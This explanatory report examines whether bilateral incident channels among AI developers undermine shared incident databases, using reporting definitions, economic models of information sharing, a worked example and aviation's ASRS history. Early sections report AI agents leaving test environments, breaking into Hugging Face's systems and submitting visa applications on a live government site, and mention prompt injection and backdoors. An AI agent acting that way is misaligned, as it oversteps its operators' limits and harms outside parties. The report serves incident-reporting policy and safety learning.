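# Shared incident databases for AI developers, and whether bilateral channels undermine them

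## What incidents, shared databases and bilateral channels are

An AI incident database collects reports of events in which AI systems caused harm or went beyond what their operators allowed. Airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals have long contributed to similar databases so that organisations can learn from each other's failures. AI developers can also report an incident directly to a single recipient, such as a rival developer, a company that their system damaged, a testing firm or a government office. Anyone who designs reporting rules for AI needs to know whether the two methods help or hinder each other.

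Suppose a developer finds that one of its agents (a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision) has left its test environment and entered another company's systems. The owner of those systems needs to know at once. The firm that ran the test also needs to know, because it may have left the route open and may be running the same test for other clients. Rival developers train similar agents and could soon see the same behaviour. If the developer tells only one of them, the others won't find out unless somebody passes the report on.

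Several such cases came to light in 2026. In the most prominent, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public learned of the recent cases only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. GovAI concludes that current rules do not reliably ensure that developers report such events, or that anyone investigates them independently and shares the lessons with other firms.

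### Incidents, near misses, hazards and vulnerabilities

The word "incident" has no settled meaning in AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on nine American industries and distinguishes four stages on the way to harm. A hazard is a condition of the system itself. A situation arises when the hazard meets an outside environment. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that did.

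For example, a test machine might have an open route to the internet that its operators believe they have closed. The open route is the hazard, and starting an agent on the machine creates the situation. It is a near miss if the agent finds the route and tries but fails to log in to a stranger's website, and a harm event if it gets in and copies customer records.

In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could readily have become an incident but did not. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, but separating the two is more useful because a reporting duty can cover one and not the other.

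A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) or an opening for data poisoning, where an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. A developer can report a vulnerability before anything has happened. Hazards are broader, since a hazard can lead to harm without an attacker. The distinction is slightly less clear with agents. The open route in the example is a hazard, and it becomes a vulnerability in practice once the agent itself starts looking for ways out.

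*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards body, proposed sorting AI incidents into two categories by cause. The first covers attacks on an AI system, such as theft of a model, and the second covers harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. NIST is considering a similar division within its core incident-response guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and possibly a second on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

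On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes this wording to an executive order on official vocabulary, so the term does not indicate how capable a given system is.

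The central term defined in the practices is "SI control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes this as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. The limits may be explicit or implicit. A "control near-miss" is an event that fell short of this but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

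The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also reports that an action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. The definition therefore excludes an agent that obeys a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that the agent reads) and an agent whose model has been deliberately backdoored. The reason for the exclusion is that an agent that departs from its task on its own needs different repairs from one that an attacker has hijacked. But two break-ins that do identical damage can be filed differently, and the developer has to establish the cause before it knows where to file each one. In a TechRadar column, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot. Mitiga sells security services, so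 the complaint deserves some caution, though it describes the definition accurately.

A case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows how much these definitions differ. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the company asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a live State Department website, where it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems. This looks like a control incident under the October practices, if the actions count as "significant". It would probably be a near miss under Wei and Heim's scheme, since nobody was harmed. Raunak and Cihon's working definition requires actual harm, so it would exclude the event. Report counts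 from two databases are therefore comparable only if both databases would accept the same events.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that runs an agreement to exchange safety information among its members, who include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In May 2026 it presented a three-way distinction at the NIST workshop. Its paper *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* gives a fuller version.

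As the Forum uses the term, information sharing is continuous, runs in many directions, and doesn't need a particular event to trigger it. Its purpose is collective learning and prevention. Incident reporting begins with a specific event that meets defined criteria. The developer notifies an authority within a set period, information generally flows one way, and the purpose is oversight. Incident response happens in real time, while the developer and those affected contain the damage and recover. The direction in which information flows during a response depends on the case.

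After the agent entered another company's systems, its developer would telephone that company (response), file a notice with an authority if the law required one (reporting), and some weeks later explain to other developers how the agent got out (sharing). The three messages contain the same facts but have different deadlines and uses, which is some reason to doubt that one simply replaces another.

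The Forum does see a way they interfere. It argues that if taking part in a sharing arrangement exposes a company to regulatory reporting duties, the company will rationally limit what it shares. It also says that voluntary sharing suits near misses and early warning signs better than formal reporting does, and that overly broad mandates could discourage such sharing. The argument is plausible, but the Forum offers no measurements to support it, and its members have an interest in narrow duties. The argument is also about legal exposure, which could lead a company to hold back from a shared database even if it had no bilateral channels.

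### Pools, pairs and the mixed form

A shared database, or pool, is a collection of incident reports that many organisations contribute to and learn from. A custodian receives, checks and stores the reports, and decides what to release to whom. Some pools have a contribution rule, which gives access only to those who report, while others are open to everybody. The best-known AI collections, including the AI Incident Database and the AI Vulnerability Database, take submissions from the public, filter them and publish the results. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and find that these public collections often lack the information needed for safety learning.

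A bilateral channel is an arrangement in which one organisation passes incident information directly to one other organisation. It can be a contract with a reporting clause or informal contact between two security teams that have each other's phone numbers.

A pool lets many developers exchange information with fewer connections than bilateral channels would require. If each of n developers has a direct channel to every other, each needs n − 1 channels, and the total is n(n − 1)/2 because every channel serves two developers. Six developers therefore need 15 channels, and twenty need 190. With a pool, six developers need six connections and twenty need twenty. A twenty-first developer would need 20 new channels in the pairwise network but only one connection to the pool.

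A real network may need far fewer bilateral channels than the formula gives, because not every pair of developers has much to tell each other. The formula also counts all connections equally, although joining a pool requires more trust than opening a bilateral channel. Each member must trust the custodian, and indirectly every other member, with an account of its own failure. A leak from the custodian exposes everybody's reports, while a leak from a bilateral channel exposes those of two firms.

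The two arrangements can also be combined, with a direct notice going to its recipient and either the sender or the recipient copying it to the pool. Reporting of bird strikes on commercial aircraft already combines several streams in this way. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems capture 91% of wildlife collisions. Most of those reports arrive through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports in the database and added useful detail to another 7% that had also come in from elsewhere. However, these streams were designed to feed a common database, and a pilot who reports a bird reveals nothing valuable to a competitor. The example shows that separate channels can feed a pool, but not that rival AI developers would let theirs do so.

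### Four recipients

Bilateral channels differ a great deal according to who is at the other end.

A rival developer reading an incident report wants to know what the agent did, why the controls failed and what fixed them, which is roughly what readers of a shared database want to know. Of the bilateral channels, direct messages between developers could therefore most easily replace reports to the database.

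An affected party needs to know that the intruder was in its own systems, when, and what it touched. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through to reach its final target, and to give those parties' responders timelines and transcripts. An entry in a shared database would not provide this, especially if it left out names. A developer also cannot set up channels to affected parties in advance, because it does not know whose systems its agents will enter. The column in TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates that about half reached an outside party. None of the outside parties it lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so a database shared only among developers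 would not have reached any of them.

An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model, and it may share responsibility for what went wrong. According to the same column, test machines in several of Anthropic's cases were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. A report to an evaluator can also protect its other clients if the evaluator corrects its set-up for all of them, but a developer making the same mistake with a different evaluator would learn nothing from that report.

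A government can receive a report because the law requires it or because the developer volunteers it. Under the October practices, operators first meet their legal duties and then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to designated centres at NIST and the NSA. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force formed that month, went further and told developers they must disclose incidents immediately, as Hoefer reports. Unlike the other recipients, a government can punish the sender. It can also act as custodian of a pool, or forward what it receives to one.

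One organisation can fill two of these roles. When Anthropic reported the visa applications to the government, the State Department was both an authority and the owner of the website the model had used.

### Choices in the design of a reporting system

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions, which apply to a pool and to a bilateral channel alike.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
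| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability for harm |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, industry employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open; confidential; anonymous |
| Action after the report | Information sharing; information disclosure; audit; regulatory action |

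A reporting system's goal constrains most of its other design choices. Wei and Heim observe that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals often call for opposite designs: people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. They suggest that a country with both goals could need more than one system. If they are right, the existence of several channels is not in itself evidence that one is diverting reports from another.

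Shared databases can offer reporters more anonymity than bilateral channels. The recipient of a bilateral report ordinarily knows who sent it. The custodian of a shared database may also know the sender, but can de-identify the report before other members read it by removing details that would reveal who reported or whose system failed. Lawmakers can create a safe harbour, a legal promise that, within stated limits, nobody will use a report against the reporter. A safe harbour can cover either arrangement, but if it covers only one, developers have a reason to prefer that one.

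### Displacement and its rival

The argument against bilateral channels is that a report sent through one replaces a report that would have gone to the shared database. A developer that has already told the two rivals it cares about may see little point in writing the incident up again for fifteen others. The opposing argument is that bilateral channels lead to reports that would not otherwise be written. When the affected company needs an account by tomorrow, somebody writes one, and the shared database can then collect it.

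Suppose six developers each file ten incident reports a year with a shared database, and two of them then agree to inform each other directly. If those two drop to four reports each while the other four developers still file ten, and the missing incidents appear in the pair's private correspondence, that suggests the direct channel is displacing shared reporting. If the pair's filings hold steady or rise, and many of them began as direct notices, that is evidence against displacement.

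Real observations would be harder to interpret. The two developers might file fewer reports because they had fewer incidents, perhaps because the direct exchange helped them prevent some. To rule this out, an observer needs a count of incidents that does not depend on the developers' own reports, for instance from the companies whose systems the agents entered. The number of filings can also stay at ten while the reports become less detailed, if the developers send each other the full account and give the shared database only a paragraph. And some reports in a bilateral channel do not replace reports to the database, because without the channel the developer would have told nobody.

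## Economic models of reporting to a pool and trading in pairs

Reporting an incident to competitors takes work and carries risks for a developer, while most of the benefit goes to others. Engineers have to reconstruct what happened and write it up. The report may embarrass the company, help a rival or be used as evidence in a lawsuit. The other developers can use it to check their own systems for the same fault. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a collective action problem. Each AI developer risks its reputation by sharing incidents, and has even less reason to share if it doubts that competitors will do the same. The paper proposes that developers report anonymously to a trusted third party as long as no regulation requires them to report.

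Anonymity would reduce the embarrassment of reporting, but economic models of computer security show that firms may keep quiet even when reporting is free and damages nobody's reputation.

### Free-riding on a partner's work

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each spend money to protect a set of data. Call firm 1's spending x₁ and its loss from a breach L₁. Each firm passes on a share θ of its security knowledge, where θ lies between 0 and 1. Firm 1 therefore benefits from its own spending and from θ₂x₂, the part of firm 2's spending that reaches it as knowledge. It chooses x₁ to minimise its total expected cost:

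P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) · L₁ + x₁

P₁ is the probability of a breach. More spending by either firm lowers this probability, though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. Firm 1 spends until another dollar would cut its expected loss by exactly a dollar.

In the simplest version of the model, knowledge from the partner is a perfect substitute for a firm's own spending. Suppose each firm would spend 100 alone, and an enforceable agreement makes each share half of what it knows with the other. Each firm then spends about 67 and receives the equivalent of about 33 from its partner, so both get the same protection as before for two-thirds of the spending.

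If firm 1 stops sharing while firm 2 continues, firm 2 no longer learns anything from firm 1 and goes back to spending 100. Firm 1 still benefits from half of that, so it needs to spend only 50, which saves it another 17 compared with keeping the agreement. Firm 2 has the same incentive to stop sharing, and once neither firm shares, both spend 100 again. Gordon and colleagues prove that if the firms are free to choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is for both to share nothing.

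In this result, firm 1 loses by sharing because firm 2, having learned from firm 1, does less work of its own and then has less to teach firm 1. Firm 1 keeps everything it knows, and the result does not depend on filing costs or competition for customers. Similarly, a developer that circulates a full analysis of how its agent escaped might find that its rivals cut back their own research on containment.

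The incentive to withhold depends on firm 2 seeing how much firm 1 shares before firm 2 sets its budget. Otherwise, firm 1's choice would not affect firm 2's spending, and firm 1 would be indifferent between sharing and withholding. Even a small cost of writing reports would then make it withhold.

Sharing always lowers the firms' total costs in this model, but it doesn't always make them more secure. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that stands to lose 100 cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 once its partner shares, and its probability of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more on security than it loses through extra breaches. The added risk leaves anyone else a breach would hurt worse off, but the calculation doesn't include them. That omission matters for AI because agents have often got into outsiders' systems.

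Gordon and colleagues also describe a payment scheme that would remove the incentive to withhold information. The body that runs the exchange charges each member for the losses that other members actually suffer, and pays it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those members would expect under the best possible arrangement. A member that withholds useful information therefore pays for the losses that result. In equilibrium, the charges and subsidies cancel out on average. The scheme is difficult to run because the body has to verify every loss and know each member's chance of a breach. It is hard to see how a custodian of AI incidents would calculate the losses from an incident like the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted.

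The evidence in the paper is thin, as its authors acknowledge. They cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident. Fewer than 10% notified an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), an industry body that pools security information. These figures fit the prediction of free-riding, but they would also fit companies staying silent out of embarrassment or fear of being sued.

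The model's main simplification is that a firm neither gains nor loses when its rival suffers a breach. Gordon and colleagues assume this to show that sharing can fail even without rivalry. They note that a firm that wins customers from a rival's breach would have another reason to stay silent.

### When a rival's security helps sales

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, put the competition for customers back in and reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their model two firms sell similar products. Each first chooses how much to invest in security (t) and how much security information to share (s, between 0 and 1), and then both set prices. Security and sharing shift the demand for firm i's product by

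tᵢ − k·tⱼ + d·tⱼ·sⱼ − g(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Firm i's own investment attracts customers, and its rival's investment draws some of them away, at a rate k below 1. The term with d is the confidence customers gain in firm i because its rival shares what it has learned. The last term, g, is the cost of leaks. It grows as firm i discloses more and shrinks as the rival discloses more, since customers may then hear about the rival's breaches too.

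Leaks were a practical concern at the time. In January 2003 the security company Next Generation Software Services broke off relations with CERT, the US government-sponsored centre for reporting internet security problems. The company claimed that CERT had passed its vulnerability reports to third parties, including potential competitors.

In the formula, firm i gets no direct benefit from its own disclosures, which only expose it to leaks. It benefits indirectly, through prices. When firm i shares, customers trust the rival's product more, so the rival can charge more, which lets firm i raise its own price. Up to a point, the higher price is worth more than the cost of leaks, so each firm shares some information but never all of it.

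In the model, firms share more when their products are closer substitutes, because such firms compete harder on price and sharing softens that competition. Larger firms also share more, because they earn the benefit on more sales. One firm's sharing encourages the other to share. If one firm commits before its rival decides, it shares more than it would if they decided at the same time, and both make higher profits. This is a reason to get a large developer to join a pool early and publicly.

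All of this requires d to be positive. Gal-Or and Ghose find that neither firm shares anything if a firm's sharing reduces demand for its rival's product. Either sign is plausible for AI. An agent that breaks into a stranger's systems may make customers wary of every developer's agents, in which case each developer benefits from helping the others avoid such incidents. But customers may instead move to a developer with a cleaner record.

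Gal-Or and Ghose show that firms have less incentive to share information that lowers a rival's cost per unit sold, because the rival then cuts its prices. An incident report that let a rival run its agents with fewer human supervisors might have this effect.

In this model, customers pay for part of the firms' gain through higher prices. Welfare is still higher with sharing than without it, provided that the firms don't use their meetings to fix prices. Firms acting independently share less than would maximise their joint profits, and even that amount would be less than is best for society.

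### What a contribution rule changes

In both of these models, a firm receives whatever the other firm discloses, however little it discloses itself. A contribution rule prevents this by excluding firms that don't report. Banks that exchange data on their operating losses use such a rule.

Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, a 2018 survey, compare unilateral disclosure with quid pro quo exchange across a large body of research. Most of that research concerns firms that hold private information about demand or costs. Suppose that several firms are unsure about the same market demand, and that each firm's best response to a rival's expansion is to cut back. A firm does best to conceal its information if disclosure is unilateral. If instead the whole industry exchanges information on a quid pro quo basis, pooling is profitable when

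ε/δ < 2/(n + 1)

The ratio ε/δ measures how closely the products compete, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones, and n is the number of firms. The limit on ε/δ is 0.67 for two firms, 0.29 for six and just under 0.10 for twenty. Quid pro quo can therefore sustain an exchange that would otherwise fail, but with many competitors it does so only if their products are quite different.

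This seems to contradict Gal-Or and Ghose, who find that close competition encourages sharing, but the firms in their model share security information rather than information about demand. If every firm learns that demand is high, they all expand production and the price falls. Nothing similar happens when every developer learns how to stop an agent from leaving its test environment. Most incident reports are probably closer to security information, although competitors can also learn from a detailed report what a developer is building and when it might release it.

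A contribution rule also makes a large pool more attractive than a small one, because each new member brings reports that only contributors can read. In a related argument, Pagano and Jappelli wrote in 1993 that credit registers, in which lenders pool information about borrowers, grow more valuable with each member. The same property makes a pool hard to start, since the first few members get little in return for their reports.

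The rule's main weakness is that a custodian can see whether a member has filed a report but not whether it has reported every incident. Trade associations face the same problem. Gordon and colleagues recount a 1993 analysis by Ziv of firms that exchange information about their production costs. Each firm has an incentive to understate its costs, because competitors will then expect it to produce a lot and leave it more of the market. Ziv's solution was to charge firms a higher fee for reporting lower costs, which makes lying expensive. An equivalent for incidents would charge developers more for reporting fewer of them, which would penalise those that really had few.

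Currarini and Feri describe models in which firms can prove what they know. Firms with good news disclose it, the market assumes the worst about firms that stay silent, and eventually every firm discloses. But this can break down when outsiders don't know whether a firm has any news. Outsiders often face this uncertainty with AI incidents, because a developer that reports nothing may have had no incidents, failed to notice them, or be hiding them.

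### Private deals between two firms

*Information Sharing Networks in Oligopoly* (Currarini and Feri, 2008) models firms that share information through separate deals with each other, with no central body collecting it. Each firm observes one piece of information about market demand. Before seeing it, any two firms can agree to exchange their pieces truthfully, and neither has to tell anyone else. In this model, a network of deals is stable if no firm wants to end one of its deals and no two firms both want to add a new one.

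In the basic case, every piece of information is equally informative and independent of the others. If n firms know a piece, it adds an amount proportional to 1/(n + 1)² to each firm's expected profit, so its value to each falls as more firms learn it. A firm that keeps its own piece to itself gets 1/4, or 0.25. If two isolated firms traded, each would have two pieces that both firms know, worth 2 × 1/9, or about 0.22. Both would be worse off, so they don't trade.

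With three firms, the result changes. Suppose all three have exchanged information, and one considers ending its deal with another. Its own piece of information and the other firm's are each worth 1/16 to it, or 0.125 together. If it ends the deal, it loses the other firm's piece, but the value of its own rises to 1/9, or about 0.11, because only two firms still know it. That is less than 0.125, so the firm keeps the deal.

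Under these incentives, several outcomes are stable, including no sharing at all and trade between every pair of firms. Firms can also settle into closed groups of different sizes, each of which works like a small pool. With eight firms, for example, a group of three and a group of five can coexist. Members of the larger group would like to trade with the smaller one, but the three refuse because five firms already have the information offered in return.

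An industry could therefore remain divided just because of how its firms first grouped themselves. This gives some support to the worry that private channels undermine pools, though in the basic case a lone pair wouldn't form a channel. A pair may form one if the firms' information is correlated, because two firms that trade can then make better guesses about what the others know without telling them anything. With enough firms and strong enough correlation, some pair will want to trade, so an industry with no sharing is no longer stable.

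Correlation also affects who gets left out. In a four-firm version, three firms can form a group while the fourth stays outside. When the correlation is below about 0.62, the outsider prefers to keep its information to itself. Between about 0.62 and 0.71, the outsider and at least one group member agree to trade. Above about 0.71, the outsider would like to join, but the other three exclude it because they can already infer most of what it knows. *Information sharing networks in linear quadratic games* (Currarini and Feri, 2014) likewise finds that correlation helps information to spread but may keep it from spreading fully. If leading AI developers train similar agents on similar tasks, they may see similar failures and could decide that smaller developers have little to add.

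*Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Currarini and Feri, 2021) finds that when firms' information differs in quality, their sharing networks tend to have a core and a periphery, with the more valuable information in the core. In the 2008 version of the paper, a core firm trades information with every other firm, while a peripheral firm trades with the core and perhaps a few neighbours. If AI followed this pattern, the largest developers would become hubs for incident information instead of forming a closed pair.

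It is doubtful how much of this applies to incident reports. In the models, firms commit in advance to telling the truth, whereas a developer usually decides what to disclose after it knows how bad the incident was. The information in the models also loses value when competitors have it, but a fix for a faulty test environment works just as well when five other developers have made it, even if it no longer gives anyone an advantage.

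### Why rivals talk, and when they stop passing things on

Economists also have an explanation for why rivals talk frankly without a signed agreement. In one example, engineers at two companies take turns suggesting improvements to a control, each building on the last. An engineer who lies or says nothing leaves the other company less well informed, which helps the engineer's own company compete. But the other engineer then can't produce the next improvement, so both companies lose it.

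Let p be the chance that the listener can improve on what it has just heard, and let β be the value of each new improvement as a fraction of the one before. Let θ be the share of customers for whom the two companies compete. Honest conversation can continue as long as

p·β ≥ θ

With p = 0.5 and β = 0.95, for instance, the conversation continues as long as the companies compete for no more than 47.5% of their customers. If improvements didn't depend on honest answers to earlier ones, each company would do better by misleading the other, and the conversation would end.

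Two security teams on a call can test each other's ideas the same afternoon, which a shared database has difficulty reproducing. A developer that files a report may wait weeks for a useful response, or never get one. Without the direct channel, the two teams would never learn some of what they discover together, so the pool has not lost that knowledge.

The same reasoning suggests that pairs will be selective about what they pass on. To bring in a third company, one of them has to hand over everything the pair has worked out in return for a chance of the next improvement, which is less worthwhile the more the pair has found. With the values above and a customer overlap of 10%, a company would start a new conversation only after six or fewer improvements. A pool that relies on pairs to forward their findings might therefore receive many reports but miss the most useful ones.

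### A worked example with six developers

The following example uses hypothetical numbers chosen to show how displacement can happen. Developers A and B each have 10 incident reports, and four small developers have 2 each, for a total of 28. A report adds 1 to the payoff of every other developer that reads it. Filing a report in the pool subtracts 1 from the filing developer's payoff, because the developer has to remove confidential details and follow the custodian's format. Sending it through a private channel between A and B subtracts 0.5 from the sender's payoff. For now, the pool's contribution rule requires each member to file all its reports.

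The rule does essential work here. Without it, A could read the other 18 reports and file none, and would gain 18. A small developer could read 26 for nothing. Each developer would save money by withholding whatever the others did, so the pool would be empty. With the rule, A has the following choices, assuming for the moment that B makes the same ones:

| Arrangement | Value of what A reads | A's filing cost | A's net gain |
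|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full pool only | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Private A–B channel only | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Full pool and private channel | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Full pool and private channel, with copying at 0.5 per report | 18 | 10 | 8 |

If the channel already exists, joining the pool as well would reduce A's gain from 5 to 3, because A already has B's reports and would add only the 8 from the small developers, at a cost of 10. A therefore stays out, and so does B. Yet each would gain 8 if they closed the channel and both joined the pool.

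A and B would have to move to the pool together. If A left the channel while B stayed out of the pool, A would pay 10 to read 8 reports, a net loss of 2. If both had joined the pool before anyone proposed a channel, neither would have a reason to leave, since the channel alone is worth less to them. So which arrangement survives can depend on which appears first.

The small developers bear most of the loss. In the full pool, each small developer reads 26 reports and files 2, for a gain of 24. The total gain for all six developers is 2 × 8 + 4 × 24 = 112. With the A–B channel and a separate pool for the small developers, A and B gain 5 each. Each small developer reads 6 reports and files 2, for a gain of 4, and the total falls to 26. Of the 86 lost, the small developers bear 80 and A and B bear 6, so the two companies whose decision causes the loss have little reason to notice it.

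A low cost of copying reports to the pool solves the problem. Suppose A has already written a report for B and can send a version to the pool at an extra cost of c. Using both arrangements gives A a gain of 18 − 5 − 10c, and the channel alone gives 5, so A joins the pool if c is below 0.8. At a copying cost of 0.5, A gains 8, the same as from the pool alone, and the total returns to 112 with the channel still open. The custodian could lower the cost by accepting direct notices in their original form and removing the confidential details itself.

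If copying remained expensive, a subsidy of slightly more than 2 each could also make it worthwhile for A and B to file in the pool while they keep their channel. The small developers could easily pay this, since they would gain 80 between them. The subsidy might be temporary, because once A and B both file everything in the pool, they learn nothing new from their channel and would each save 5 by closing it.

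### Which assumptions the result depends on

Reports are unlikely to be equally valuable. Suppose each report from a small developer is worth v to A and B, with everything else as before. When v is below 0.625, A and B prefer their channel to the pool even if they can coordinate. When v is above 1.25, they join the pool despite the channel, and the displacement disappears. Between these values, they stay in the channel even though the pool would leave them better off. Adding members has a similar effect to raising v. With six small developers instead of four, A would get 12 additional reports from the pool for its filing cost of 10, and would join.

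The requirement to file everything is also hard to enforce. Suppose the custodian can check only that each member has filed at least one report. A can then file one, keep nine back and still read everything in the pool. If all six developers do this, the pool contains six reports. A and B will want their private channel as well. Each receives the other's 10 reports privately, reads four from the small developers and incurs 6 in filing costs, for a gain of 8. The small developers gain 4 each, and the total is 32. A count of members would show no displacement, because every developer belongs to the pool and passes the custodian's check, even though most of the information travels privately.

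The example also assumes that the channel gives A everything it would learn from B's reports in the pool. If the private messages carry less than 80% of that value, perhaps because they are hurried first notices, A will join the pool as long as B files there. But if de-identification strips a pool report of its technical detail, the report may be worth much less than the private version, and A and B would then keep their channel even if they also joined the pool.

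If A and B must warn each other within hours, closing their direct channel is not an option, and they choose only whether to report to the pool as well. At the full filing cost, they still don't. At a copying cost of 0.5, they do, and each gains 3 more than from the channel alone. Urgency therefore strengthens the case for lowering the copying cost and weakens the case for restricting direct channels.

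The outcome is different when the recipient has no reports to trade. Suppose A has to notify ten companies whose systems its agents entered, and has no channel to B. A learns nothing about incidents elsewhere by sending these notices, so the pool keeps its full value of 18. If A can reuse the notices at a cost of 0.5 each, it gains 13 by joining the pool, compared with 8 if it had to write the reports from scratch. Channels to affected parties would therefore encourage reporting to the pool. A channel to an evaluator or a government could have the same effect, unless the recipient tells A so much about other developers' incidents that A no longer needs the pool.

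The totals also cover only the six developers. In a full pool, developers read one another's reports 140 times, against 44 when A and B share only with each other. If some of those readings prevent incidents that would have hurt outsiders, the public also loses from the split. A and B have no reason to take this loss into account, but it gives a government a reason to pay for the copying or require it.

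The result depends most on how much a developer gains or loses when its rivals learn from its failures. Five developers read each of A's 10 reports in the pool, making 50 readings, compared with 10 in the channel. If A loses more than 0.075 per reading, because the reading helps a competitor, exposes A to a leak or adds to its legal risk, A and B prefer the channel outright, and copying at 0.5 is no longer enough to get them to join the pool. But if A gains more than 0.05 per reading, because fewer incidents elsewhere make customers trust all AI agents, it joins the pool even at the full filing cost. These thresholds are only about an eighth of a report's value apart, so leaks by the custodian could end a pool that careful de-identification would have sustained.

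## Aviation: a central database fed by company programmes

American aviation has had a shared incident database for fifty years. Airlines and the air traffic service also run their own reporting programmes, and many of these send copies of their reports to the database. This is close to the mixed arrangement in the worked example, where A and B keep their private channel and send the pool a copy.

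### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was heading for Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. A controller cleared the crew for the approach when they were at 7,000 feet and about 44 nautical miles from the airport. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet immediately. The chart required aircraft to stay above 3,400 feet until they passed a point called Round Hill, but the crew seem to have concentrated on a side view of the approach that omitted Round Hill. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

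A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain (Hooey, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, 2021). The crew realised their mistake only when they reviewed the approach after landing. They reported it through a programme that United had started that January, which promised anonymity and no punishment, and United sent a notice to all its pilots. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for getting such details to other airlines' pilots.

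United did tell one outsider about the near miss at the time, according to Connell (2016) in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*: the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control. A United representative contacted the Dulles tower and came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance at about 30 nautical miles and watch the flights on radar when they had time, but Flight 514 got its clearance at 44 nautical miles.

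The FAA had received similar warnings before. The US Air Force questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967. TWA itself wrote in 1970 that clearances without a stated altitude were potentially disastrous, and the FAA cautioned its controllers that December, then cancelled the notice six months later. At the public hearing after the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known pilots might misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach". Three organisations had each reported directly to the regulator, and none learned what the other two had reported.

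A shared database might not have saved the flight either, because six weeks is a short time to receive a report, recognise its importance and brief every crew. United also had some reason to treat the event as one crew's slip, because it asked several of its pilots to read the same chart and they all read it correctly. It decided it had nothing to recommend to the FAA. But anyone who had seen United's report alongside TWA's letter would have had much more reason to suspect a fault in the procedure.

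### Why the regulator handed its programme to NASA

Witnesses at the hearing also testified that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA started an Aviation Safety Reporting Program on 30 April 1975, but people using it had to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

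The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports. NASA does aviation research, and it has no enforcement responsibility, as the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) points out. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. Billings, who helped to design it, counted 1,464 reports in its first quarter.

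The FAA gave up control of the raw data but still pays for most of the system. Under the arrangement Connell describes, the FAA reimburses NASA for running it, and NASA pays for the director. The FAA also has a seat on the advisory committee. With the exceptions described below, it can't read a report until NASA has de-identified it, but it could still weaken the system by cutting the budget. It's hard to tell how much the handover itself increased reporting, since the FAA had run the programme alone for only a year.

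### From a pilot's report to an alert

Anyone can file a report. NASA's table for February 2026 lists 8,846 reports. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of them, private and other general aviation pilots 16%, and flight attendants 15%. Mechanics, dispatchers and controllers sent about 3% each. The reporter fills in a form online or on paper, with a strip at the top for name and contact details.

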